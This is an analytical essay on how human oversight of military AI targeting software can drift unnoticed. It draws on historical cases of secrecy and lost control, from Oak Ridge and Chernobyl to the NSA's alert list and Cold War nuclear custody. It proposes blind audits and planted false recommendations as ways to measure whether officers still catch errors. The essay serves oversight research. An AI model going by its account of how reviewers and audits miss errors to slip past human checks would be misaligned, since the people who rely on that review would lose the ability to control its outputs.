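Having several suppliers might help with oversight. If two models reviewed the same images and disagreed, an officer would have a reason to look more closely. So far, though, officials have praised the new models for other qualities. Michael said Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, Elon Musk's model, "way faster than both". When software produces recommendations faster, officers must either review them faster or let them pile up.

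Some officials are already pushing their staff to use AI more. One told Vincent that team members must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another complained that the Pentagon's general-purpose platform did not let staff build agents and that the same work went far faster at home. Both asked for anonymity to speak candidly.

Changing models also makes drift harder to measure. If officers rejected 4 percent of Claude's recommendations in January and 1 percent of ChatGPT's in August, the new model might be better, or the officers might have stopped checking. To find out which, an inspector would have to give both models the same past cases and check their answers independently. That would require access to Claude, which the Pentagon has been removing from its networks.

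## When secrecy keeps insiders from noticing

Szilard, Oppenheimer and Anthropic all knew what they were objecting to. People who hope to get the truth out of a secret program usually rely on insiders like them, who know it and sooner or later tell an inspector, a legislator or a reporter. But under compartmentalization, each insider learns only the part of a secret that the job requires, so they can all miss a danger that appears only when someone puts two parts together. Something like this happened at an American uranium plant, in the Soviet nuclear industry and at the US National Security Agency (NSA), although in each case somebody knew at least some of the facts.

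### Uranium at Oak Ridge

In 1944 the Manhattan Project's plant at Oak Ridge was starting to separate uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. The bomb's designers worked at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and the army wanted to keep their knowledge there. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist on the project, recalled in his talk *Los Alamos From Below* that senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be, and that the people under them did not know what they were making.

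The army had considered the risk of an accidental chain reaction. Its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms in Feynman's recollection, and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. They did not know that water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Dissolved in water, perhaps a hundredth as much uranium could start a chain reaction. In a safety report at the time, Feynman put the limit for half-enriched uranium in water at 350 grams. Radiation from an accident could have killed people nearby, though it would not have flattened the town as a bomb would.

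Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, discovered the danger while investigating why Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong. He had insisted on visiting the plant, against the army's policy. There he saw workers wheeling along a large bottle of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material in the same way, and they saw no reason not to. In Feynman's telling, the army complained that letting information in had upset the staff.

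Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium the plant could safely keep in one place, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge that April. The situation was worse than Segrè had reported. He had noticed boxes stacked in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through walls. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff storage rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations and redesigned the plant.

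Feynman told this story to amuse an audience three decades later, and some of his numbers are guesses, but it is clear enough who knew what. Physicists at Los Alamos understood slow neutrons, and workers at Oak Ridge knew where the boxes stood, but apparently nobody knew both until Segrè's visit. Before then, a worker willing to warn a senator would not have known about the danger.

Feynman saw a milder version of the problem among the young army engineers who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos. They had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what their numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months and started inventing better methods. Feynman had also become their supervisor, so the explanation was not the only change, but people who don't know what a number stands for will have trouble seeing that it is wrong.

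### The Leningrad accident

On November 30, 1975, staff at the Leningrad nuclear power station were taking one of a reactor's two turbines out of service when an operator disconnected the wrong generator and the reactor shut down. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct what followed, mostly from memoirs. Xenon, which absorbs neutrons, builds up in a reactor that has just shut down and makes it hard to restart. The operators restarted it anyway by pulling out nearly all the control rods, which the operating rules forbade. Power rose in only one small region of the core, but it rose so fast that the casings around the fuel there failed. A fuel channel burst, and radioactive material escaped over the surrounding area.

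The Soviet Union was building reactors of the same type at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, and within days the government gave final approval for two more there. But the Leningrad station belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the nuclear weapons program, while Chernobyl belonged to the energy ministry. The weapons ministry investigated its own accident and did not let the energy ministry's people take part or read the findings. Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl, was training at Leningrad at the time. When he went to the control room the next day, he could not read the shift log because the director had forbidden staff to share it with the other ministry. The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel.

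Some of the lessons did reach other plants, but without the reasons for them. Yusov and colleagues report that designers added control rods and automatic protection to this type of reactor, and raised the minimum reserve to the equivalent of 15 rods in the core. Chernobyl's operators knew the 15-rod rule but apparently did not know why it mattered so much, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review of the evidence by experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency. The operators thought the rods were there to balance power across the core. They seemed unaware that with too few rods inserted, extra steam in the core raised the power, which made more steam. Checking the reserve was also inconvenient, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each reading. On April 26, 1986, during a test at low power,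 the operators let the reserve fall below the limit, and the reactor exploded.

Military rules about AI could fail in the same way. One advocacy group has proposed that armies require officers to spend at least five seconds on each target. But officers who were never told which kinds of building the software confuses could wait five seconds and still approve the wrong target.

Secrecy explains only part of what happened at Chernobyl. In 1983 staff at Ignalina, a station in Lithuania, discovered a fault in the control rods. As the rods began to enter the core, they briefly raised the power at the bottom, so an emergency shutdown could make things worse. This time the chief engineering organization told every plant with such reactors, and said it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods. It never imposed the restriction, and apparently everyone forgot about it. The IAEA group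 also criticized the operators for changing the test plan as they went along, and it blamed a weak regulator. It considered the design changes after Leningrad very limited, whereas Yusov and colleagues cite an account that calls them serious. Better communication between the ministries might have saved the reactor, but the failure to act on the Ignalina warning is a reason to doubt it.

The concealment continued after the explosion. When Soviet experts described the accident to foreign colleagues in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators and left out the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisers were highly qualified, but they depended on what the Soviet experts chose to mention. The advisers found the account plausible and published it. They corrected it in 1992, after two Soviet commissions had re-examined the evidence.

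### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006 a secret court began letting the NSA, which intercepts communications for the US government, collect records of phone calls in bulk. Nearly all the records concerned people who were not under investigation. As a condition, the court required the agency to search the records using only phone numbers that its staff had specific reasons to connect with terrorism.

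The NSA also kept an alert list of numbers and other identifiers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with incoming phone records and flagged any match. The court's rules allowed this comparison only for identifiers that staff had approved under the required standard. By January 15, 2009, staff had approved 1,935 of the 17,835 identifiers on the list, about 11 percent.

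Justice Department lawyers discussed the list with NSA staff at a briefing on January 9, 2009, and on January 15 the government told the court that the list contained unreviewed identifiers. On January 28 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) demanded the name of everyone in the executive branch who had known this, and the date each had found out. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of March 2 describes how the court had been misinformed. In August 2006 an NSA lawyer drafted the agency's first report to the court, which said that staff had checked every foreign number on the list against the standard. He asked colleagues to make sure that everything in the draft was true, but people who knew how the list worked did not correct him. According to the agency, the lawyers and the technical staff had meant different things by the same words without realizing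 it. The NSA repeated the false description in its later reports, including one in December 2008. It also told the court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

This admission can make the case seem stronger than it is. The agency's lawyers had approved procedures for comparing unapproved identifiers with the incoming records, so some insiders knew what the software did. The NSA said that some staff thought the court's limits applied only to "archived" data. The judge found that reading hard to believe and suggested that the agency might simply have treated these records like its other collections. For more than two years, nobody seems to have compared the software's behaviour with the description in the court reports.

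A smaller violation is a better example of real ignorance. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records using 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the standard. The agency had trained its analysts in the court's rules, but these analysts did not realize that their queries were reaching the restricted records, so none of them could have blown the whistle. The NSA then changed the search tool so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst failed to install the new version, and two others later searched with 280 unapproved identifiers despite the change.

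The NSA's director also ordered engineers to trace how the whole system handled the records. On February 18 they found that a second tool had been searching the records with unapproved identifiers since May 2006. The court concluded that nobody inside or outside the agency could yet say with enough certainty whether the NSA was obeying the rules. It let the NSA keep collecting records but barred analysts from searching them without case-by-case permission, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. It also demanded proof that the agency had tested any technical fix.

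The judge acknowledged that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor its own program. In an open case, lawyers for phone customers could have challenged the NSA's description of the list. The public could not read the order until 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures. Secrecy was not the only cause, though, since organizations that don't work in secret also lose track of their software.

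### The double black box

The alert list was an ordinary automated comparison, but Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, expects AI to make misunderstandings like the NSA's more common. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes national security as already a black box, because classification keeps outsiders from seeing how officials make decisions. Many AI systems are black boxes too, because users and even programmers generally can't tell why they made a particular recommendation. When an agency uses such a system in secret, outsiders have trouble checking the officials, and the officials can't fully understand their own decisions.

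In *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from her 2025 book, Deeks describes the effects inside government. An agency's lawyers may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a system. Engineers gain influence over policy when they decide which outcomes the software should favour, though they may know little law. Few senior officials can judge the technology, so those who can may fall into groupthink, and the government may understand a system's flaws only afterwards. Deeks notes that even without AI, intelligence officials once misunderstood the NSA's surveillance tools and misdescribed them to the surveillance court.

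She also suggests that AI may weaken leaks as a check on the government. Drift would weaken them further, because people can leak only what they know. Any physicist at Los Alamos could have given away the secret of the atomic bomb. But if an AI system is in effect choosing the targets, an officer who sincerely believes that he still chooses them can't reveal that he has lost control.

The opacity of the software matters less here than Deeks's phrase might suggest. Programmers could have read every line of the code behind the alert list, yet the list still did not match what the NSA's lawyers told the court. An inspector can also find out whether officers catch an AI system's errors by counting the right ones, even if she doesn't understand why the system makes them.

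### Better software or careless officers

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day. At first 100 are wrong, and the officers who review the recommendations reject exactly those 100. Six months later they reject 20 a day. The software may have improved and now make only 20 errors, all of which the officers catch. Or it may still make 100 errors, and the officers catch only 20 because they are now hurrying.

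| | The software improved | The officers stopped checking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per day | 20 | 100 |
| Rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Approved | 980 | 980 |
| Errors among the approvals | 0 | 80 |
| Errors expected in 200 audited approvals | 0 | About 16 |

The rejection rate is 2 percent in both cases, so a commander can't use it to work out which one he has. The officers can't tell either, because an error they miss looks to them just like a correct recommendation. The less carefully they check, the more reliable the software seems, so people who rely too much on a machine seldom notice that they do. Sometimes they learn of an error from outside, as when a mistaken strike becomes public, like the one on the school at Minab in Iran. Officers may never learn of other mistakes they approved.

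A blind audit would settle the question. An inspector picks 200 of the 980 approvals at random, mixes in some rejected recommendations, and gives them all to fresh analysts without telling them what the officers decided. If the software has improved, the analysts find no errors among the approvals. If the officers have stopped checking, 80 of the 980 approvals are errors, and the analysts find about 16 of them. The chance that a random sample of 200 would contain none of the 80 errors is less than one in a hundred million. Even a sample of 50 would contain none of them only about 1 percent of the time.

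The result also gives a rough estimate of the share of errors the officers catch. If the analysts find 16 errors in 200 approvals, the officers probably missed about 78 errors that day and caught 20, or roughly one in five of the total. The truth could also lie in between, with the software now making 50 errors and the officers catching 20, in which case the audit should find about six.

The audit doesn't take much staff time. If each check takes half an hour, 200 checks take 100 hours, or two and a half days for five people, and the audit doesn't have to happen every day. It is harder to ensure that the analysts know the right answer better than the officers did. If they look at the same blurred image and read the same explanation from the software, they may make the same mistake. They need other evidence, such as later photographs or a report from someone on the ground, which in a war can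 take weeks to arrive or never come.

The audit would also miss some kinds of drift. If the software became perfect, officers could approve all its recommendations without reading them and the analysts would still find no errors, even though the software was making the decisions. To detect that, an inspector would have to slip recommendations she knew were wrong into the officers' queue and see whether they rejected them. She would also need a reliable way to stop anybody from firing at a planted target.

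### Who could run the audit

A company that wanted such an audit could hire an outside firm. In a classified program, the auditors would need clearances, the skill to judge a target, and independent evidence of what the target really was. They would also need to report to someone other than the commander whose staff they were checking.

The unit that uses the system has the skill and the records, but it would be evaluating its own work and would have to take analysts away from the war. The contractor may have the logs, but it rarely knows what was actually at a set of coordinates, and a bad result could cost it money. The Pentagon's operational testing office would otherwise be a natural choice, but it lost about half its staff in 2025.

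The 2024 presidential memorandum that requires lists of high-impact uses also gave agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices much of the responsibility for overseeing AI. These offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need, as Faiza Patel points out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of Deeks's book. Agencies also have chief AI officers, but the same person must promote AI and make sure that it is well tested. Patel suggests splitting the two jobs, but warns that a separate overseer might be sidelined.

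Deeks proposes an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that can see classified information. Patel supports the idea. The existing board has already reviewed facial recognition at airports, but she thinks it would need a much broader mission and more money to cover national security AI as a whole.

An inspector general is probably the best candidate available now. Inspectors general have access to secret programs, report to both Congress and the agency head, and could borrow analysts from another command. Their main weakness is that they need a reason to look, and a falling rejection rate can easily be mistaken for good news. The NSA case suggests that one office may not be enough. The Justice Department asked about the alert list, the court demanded an explanation, and it took the agency's own engineers to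 find the second tool.

### Deeks's remedies and Patel's doubts

Deeks does not believe any single reform would solve the problem. She relies most on Congress, and wants it to pass a framework statute that would set standing rules for high-risk national security AI, as an existing law does for covert action. If Congress can't agree on one, she would at least make the executive report on its use of AI. The executive already has to report on offensive cyber operations and notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff, which could build the expertise that most members lack.

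Patel, who helps run the Brennan Center's national security program, thinks reports to Congress would be better than the present arrangement. But she points out that the models Deeks borrows assume separate, identifiable actions. A covert operation has a beginning, and the president can notify Congress of it. An AI system that supports a headquarters may run continuously, and Congress would have to decide which of its outputs deserved a report. Patel also asks whether members would need inventories, case studies or simulations to judge such a system, and whether their staffs could understand them.

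Drift makes this objection stronger because it happens gradually, with no clear starting date. Congress could address this by tying the duty to a measurement. For example, an agency might have to audit a sample of approvals every month and notify the defence committees whenever officers caught fewer than nine errors in ten. That would give legislators something definite to react to, though they would still have to trust whoever did the audit.

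Within the executive branch, Deeks wants lawyers to advise on whether an agency should use a system and what data to train it on. She would also have several agencies jointly review high-risk tools, as in the process that presidents set up for targeted killings. Lawyers alone would not have helped the NSA, whose lawyers were involved from the start and wrote the inaccurate report. In her book, Deeks also says that lawyers and military operators should demand to work closely with the engineers who build and test these systems. The NSA's experience supports this, since its lawyers and technical staff misunderstood each other's vocabulary for more than two years.

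Deeks also looks for help outside the federal government. Foreign allies often see what tools American forces use, and they can withhold cooperation that the United States needs. An allied officer who spent a month in an American headquarters might notice how fast her hosts approved targets. But if her own army had bought similar software, the pace might seem normal to her.

Technology companies are also on Deeks's list, but Patel doubts they would restrain the government. They have urged agencies to adopt AI and warned that regulation would slow innovation. Deeks acknowledges that they might misrepresent how reliable their systems are or refuse to share their data. Patel was writing in July 2025, before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute showed that at least one company would turn down terms it disliked, which counts against her prediction, but the refusal did little to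 restrain the Pentagon, which changed suppliers. A contract that requires a human decision also does little if the human no longer checks the AI's output.

Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about how the military intends to use AI, including how it trains people not to defer to machines. Patel is not optimistic and warns that such statements could be boilerplate. She would rather have Congress set minimum staffing levels for oversight offices and let them report directly to its committees. She would also have agencies publish unclassified summaries of their high-impact AI systems. She cites the surveillance court's declassified opinions as evidence that this is possible, since the public has learned from them how secret programs worked and whether agencies followed the rules. To reveal drift, the summaries would have to include some measure of how well people were reviewing the system's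 output, not just a description of the software.

### The agencies' own testers

People in classified agencies could fairly reply that they have their own testers and want reliable tools more than any legislator does. Hitting the wrong target wastes a missile, leaves the real enemy alive and may kill soldiers on their own side. The history partly supports them. Segrè, the staff at Ignalina, the Justice Department's lawyers and the NSA's engineers were all insiders of some kind, and they found these problems without help from reporters or legislators. Oak Ridge dealt with its uranium problem during a world war without telling the public.

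This is good evidence that people with clearances can uncover hidden dangers. But Segrè had to overcome army policy to enter the plant, and the Justice Department's lawyers came from outside the NSA. At Leningrad the director kept a visiting engineer away from the log, and Chernobyl's staff never learned what had happened there. An agency that wants its testers to find drift would have to let them into offices where they don't normally work, which compartmentalization discourages.

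Insiders who want reliable equipment also want results, and the two can conflict. Yusov and colleagues cite an estimate that a Soviet nuclear station could lose more than a million kilowatt-hours of output in a two-hour shutdown. An engineer on the Leningrad shift recalled that the staff broke the rules to save their bonuses. Investigators later found that someone had adjusted the signals from the reactor's sensors so a protection system would let the power rise. The engineer thought only an exceptionally skilled operator could have restarted the reactor in that state. Good officers have a similar reason to hurry when their headquarters expects a certain number of targets every day.

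Military testers may also be testing the wrong thing. An acceptance test measures how often a system's recommendations are right, and a high score encourages officers to relax. The test does not measure whether those officers still catch the system's errors six months later. That can easily go unchecked, because the testers have finished with the software and the commander assumes they have already settled whether it is safe. An agency could answer this criticism by showing a cleared committee its own audits of what officers had approved. GAO's survey suggests that some parts of the Pentagon would struggle to do so.

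## Secret changes in who controlled nuclear weapons

Cold War nuclear command is the closest historical parallel to AI systems slipping from human control, because everybody knew that the weapons existed but governments hid who could decide to use them. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, who had security clearances, discovered that the armed forces had loosened their control over nuclear weapons without telling the committee. On a tour of NATO bases in Europe, they found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with American guards who could have done little to stop a takeoff.

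President Dwight Eisenhower secretly gave away some of his control over American nuclear forces in advance. The public story, as Blair (2014) describes it in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, was that the American president and his Soviet counterpart kept firm control of their forces.

### Eisenhower's advance authorization

Eisenhower authorized certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies without asking him, an arrangement known as predelegation. Without it, a surprise attack might have prevented a nuclear response by killing him or cutting his links to the armed forces before he could give an order.

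In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons to defend American airspace, and he later accepted a broader authorization. A February 1957 draft in The President and the Bomb, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to military targets and to the size and number of weapons they needed, and required them to report to the president at once. Eisenhower issued the authorization that May. Officials then spent more than two years writing the detailed instructions.

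*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes when certain US commanders could use nuclear weapons without first consulting the president. They included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could act after a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on major American forces abroad, if they had no time or no means to reach the president. Their authority ended as soon as they could reach him or his successor. The instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional assaults abroad, so the commander in Europe could have answered a tank invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons.

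At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower said that delegating to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might restrict American weapons on their soil or expel US forces. Eisenhower's answer was to have only six or seven top commanders read the instructions and certify that they had shown them to nobody else. Judging by Dulles's argument, officials were hiding the arrangement from allies at least as much as from enemies.

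Eisenhower's instructions predelegating authority to release nuclear weapons stayed hidden for a long time. The historian David Rosenberg mentioned them in a 1983 journal article, which may be the first reference in print. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (March 1998) announced the first documentary proof, some forty years after Eisenhower approved the policy. The government released the instructions themselves in 2001, eight years after the Archive first asked for them, but withheld some passages, apparently because they bore on current war plans.

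The secret distorted at least one public argument. In the 1964 election, President Lyndon Johnson attacked his opponent, Barry Goldwater, for wanting to give NATO's commander more say over small nuclear weapons. Johnson had kept predelegation in force, so voters were judging Goldwater's idea without knowing how much of it was already policy. The Air Force had recently made, but never publicly showed, a film to reassure people that nobody could start a nuclear war by "unauthorized launch", according to the National Security Archive's *The Air Force versus Hollywood*. That reassurance would not have covered a commander who used Eisenhower's instructions, because his launch would have been authorized.

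President Eisenhower chose predelegation and argued over its wording, so it was not drift. It is harder to establish whether practice stayed within the limits he had set, and he clearly feared that it might not. He tightened the drafts so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". In November 1959 he told Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

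Some evidence suggests he was right to worry. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation around 1960, later wrote that the admiral in charge there had passed similar authority down to his subordinates, in a region where radio contact often failed. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a top secret document by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) that the government later released in part, describes a 1961 policy review for President John Kennedy. The review recommended ordering local commanders in Europe not to use nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without explicit authority from the president or someone acting for him. Kennedy's advisers would hardly have proposed that order if they had been sure the commanders already understood it.

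No commander ever used the authority, and Ellsberg's account rests largely on what he heard and saw as a visiting analyst. But the secrecy made his account very hard to check at the time. An inspector comparing a fleet's local orders with the president's instructions would have needed a copy of the instructions, which Eisenhower had made sure hardly anybody had.

### Bombs on allied aircraft

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had more power over its subject than any committee now has over military AI. Congress created it in 1946 with members from both chambers. It could hold hearings, write legislation and hire its own experts. From 1954, the Defense Department had to keep the committee fully and currently informed of all the department's atomic work, including matters still under discussion. Congress later copied this duty for the permanent intelligence committees. From 1958, Congress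 had 60 days to reject agreements to share nuclear information or equipment with allied forces before they took effect.

The Atomic Energy Act forbade anyone, including a foreign government, to possess an American atomic weapon. When Congress relaxed the rules on helping allies in 1958, defence officials testified that the nuclear parts of warheads and bombs would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them.

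But NATO wanted some of its forces ready to strike at very short notice. In January 1960 its supreme commander in Europe decided to put them on Quick Reaction Alert, with complete American nuclear weapons already aboard allied planes and missiles. The procedures took effect in July, and nobody told the committee.

Officials reconciled this with the law partly by using a different word. The act referred to "possession", but at a NATO meeting in December 1957 Dulles had promised to keep the warheads in American "custody", a term the act did not use. NATO's military headquarters interpreted custody to mean that anyone without authorization would have to use force to get at a weapon. It did not specify how much force, so a bomb under the wing of an allied aircraft could remain in American custody as long as one armed American stood near it.

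Some members already suspected that control was slipping. On February 2, 1960, officials testified to the committee about allies and nuclear weapons in a closed session. Ramey recounts in *The JCAE and the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that a well-informed story about the session appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning and the president discussed the subject later that day. A week later Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the committee, warned the House of a step-by-step surrender of civilian control to military pressure.

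In November and December, Holifield and four colleagues visited 15 installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, along with a member of the Atomic Energy Commission and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee. They found allied air forces' fighter-bombers standing at the runway with American bombs aboard. Agnew later recalled that at one base the only guard was a young American soldier with a rifle. The members also learned that a base relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

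Holifield described their conclusion to General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a secret session transcribed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962). He said the United States had, for practical purposes, turned the weapons over to friendly nations and kept "just a token custody". In its written report, which reached the new Kennedy administration early in 1961, the committee accused the State and Defense departments of failing to follow the intent of the law. It also told the Defense Department that answering questions about something the committee had already learned elsewhere did not count as keeping it informed.

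This case is closer to drift than predelegation was. A general chose to load the bombs when he ordered the alert, but it is hard to find anyone who decided that allied pilots should be able in practice to start a nuclear war. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the White House had given the services little written guidance, and each had gone its own way. The first arrangements for storing bombs in Britain, in 1947, rested on an oral understanding between two air force chiefs. Throughout, the paperwork recorded American custody. Senator Wallace Bennett, who had been on the tour, told Lemnitzer that local pressures could gradually soften the rule until there was "nothing much left but a paper".

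### The order for electronic locks

During the tour Agnew suggested an electronic device that would keep a weapon from working until someone used an American-held control. He was thinking of sabotage, or of what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which officers of an allied country seized the bombs. Engineers at the weapons laboratories soon developed such a lock, later known as a permissive action link. Pilots could still steal a locked bomb, but they could not readily use it without the code.

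Kennedy wondered whether American control "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, and he stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. On June 6, 1962, about eighteen months after the inspection, he signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce them. In March 1963 it gave the program the highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*.

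Kennedy's order went further than the committee wanted. Holifield had intended the locks for weapons that allies might seize, and he thought that putting them on weapons held only by Americans could cause delay for no benefit. Lemnitzer agreed. He argued that an explosion in a nuclear war might destroy the headquarters that held the codes or break the communications, leaving American soldiers with weapons they could not fire. This was a serious objection, and the same fear of lost communications had led Eisenhower to delegate authority.

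Holifield assured Lemnitzer that the committee had kept the matter completely secret and had issued no news release. But he said that most members of Congress wrongly believed the government was obeying the letter and intent of the law, and that the committee would be breaking faith with them if it went along. His clearance had let him find the problem and help fix it, but it had also made him one of the people keeping it secret.

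The general outline of the locks became public within a few years. In November 1965 the press report *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads* described them and cited congressional committee members who considered the controls about as secure as people could make them, though not foolproof.

### Why the committee noticed

Other legislators have had some of the committee's advantages, but rarely all of them. Its members could hear secret testimony, and they had used their legal powers to make officials describe the custody arrangements in 1958. They could compare that description with what they saw on the runway. Without it, they might have thought a nuclear-armed allied plane was normal practice.

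They also had technical help. Agnew understood the weapons well enough to propose a remedy that a politician would not have thought of, and another physicist, John Foster, studied the idea for the committee. Senator Rockefeller had no such expert to consult at his surveillance briefing in 2003.

Above all, Holifield and his colleagues got onto the bases, whereas the army had kept Albert Engel out of Oak Ridge for more than a year and the War Department had refused to let Truman's committee see Pasco. If Holifield had stayed in Washington and read the agreements, he would have learned that the bombs were in American custody, but he could hardly have learned that this custody consisted of one soldier with a rifle.

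The timing also helped, because the alert procedures were only about five months old, the country was not fighting a major war, and Kennedy was about to replace the officials who had allowed the arrangement. Lemnitzer told the committee that he welcomed visits and suggestions from responsible people outside the military. That would have been harder to say in wartime, when a commander under fire could have turned the visitors away for their own safety.

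Even so, the same tour could not have revealed Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders. The instructions were kept on paper in a few safes and changed nothing visible on a runway.

### Zeros on the missile locks

The history of missiles based in the United States suggests that an inspector can examine a lock and still misjudge how secure it is. Bruce Blair, who wrote *Mad Fiction*, was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles in the 1970s. He later claimed that until 1977 the eight-digit code for unlocking them was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. By Blair's account, Robert McNamara, who had pushed for such safeguards while he was Kennedy's secretary of defense, was shocked when Blair told him.

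After the claim attracted wide attention in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military said crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied with quotations from the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches would normally be set to eight zeros. To launch, a crew member turned another switch to "enable", and the checklist had no step for entering a different number first. The 1978 edition included that step. Between the two editions, the Strategic Air Command had installed new panels that needed a code sent from higher headquarters with the launch order. According to its official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, the command had to remove the enabling code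 from the launch centres to end their independent ability to launch.

These documents support Blair on the most important point, that crews had everything they needed on site before 1977. The Air Force's denial might still be true in a narrow sense, if the Air Force did not count a fixed row of zeros as a code. The zeros did not let one person start a war, because crews still had to turn their keys.

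The command made the change because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. To make up for the extra shifts, it planned to let one officer sleep while the other stayed awake. A safety rule required two qualified people to watch each other, so the command needed a technical substitute. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force had ignored it. If so, crews had been breaking the written rule for years, and the armed forces fixed the lock only when they decided to officially let officers sleep on duty.

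Secrecy does not fully explain why outsiders missed this. Thousands of launch officers had seen that the code was set to zeros, and the 1973 manual was unclassified. A senator who counted the code panels would have found one in every launch centre and might have reported that the missiles had locks. To learn more, he would have had to ask who had the code.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

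On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command in Colorado that watches for attacks, showed incoming Soviet missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape. Ten fighter jets took off from three bases before officials determined, after six minutes, that satellites had not confirmed an attack, according to New York Times reporting cited in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

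More alarms followed the next summer. On June 20, 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Goldwater, who had run against Johnson, to investigate. Their report came out less than four months later, in secret and public versions. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counted the formal conferences that duty officers had held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate sensor readings.

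| Type of conference | Number held |
|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack conference, which brings in the president | 0 |

Officers were therefore considering a possible threat about twice a week. Of the four threat assessments, one followed the training tape, one followed a faulty chip, and one was a reaction to a falling rocket body. The other was a reaction to four missiles that the Soviet Union launched for training, one of which seemed to be on an unusual path.

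A computer chip failed at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. A display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. But NORAD reported no missiles, and the satellites and radars that sent their data straight to Nebraska had detected none. The numbers on the displays also changed at random. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the warning was false, although a command aircraft in the Pacific still took off as a precaution.

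The chip was in a device that put NORAD's messages into their final form, and it had been inserting 2s in place of zeros. NORAD's officers could not see the mistake because they had no display of what NORAD was sending. On June 6 the error returned while they were trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country depended on computers but was not controlled by them, because trained people had judged the data correctly. That is a fair reading of these two incidents. But the officers could catch the error only because they could also see the raw sensor signals, which did not pass through the faulty device. If an officer reviewing targets sees only what one AI system shows him, he has no independent source to check it against.

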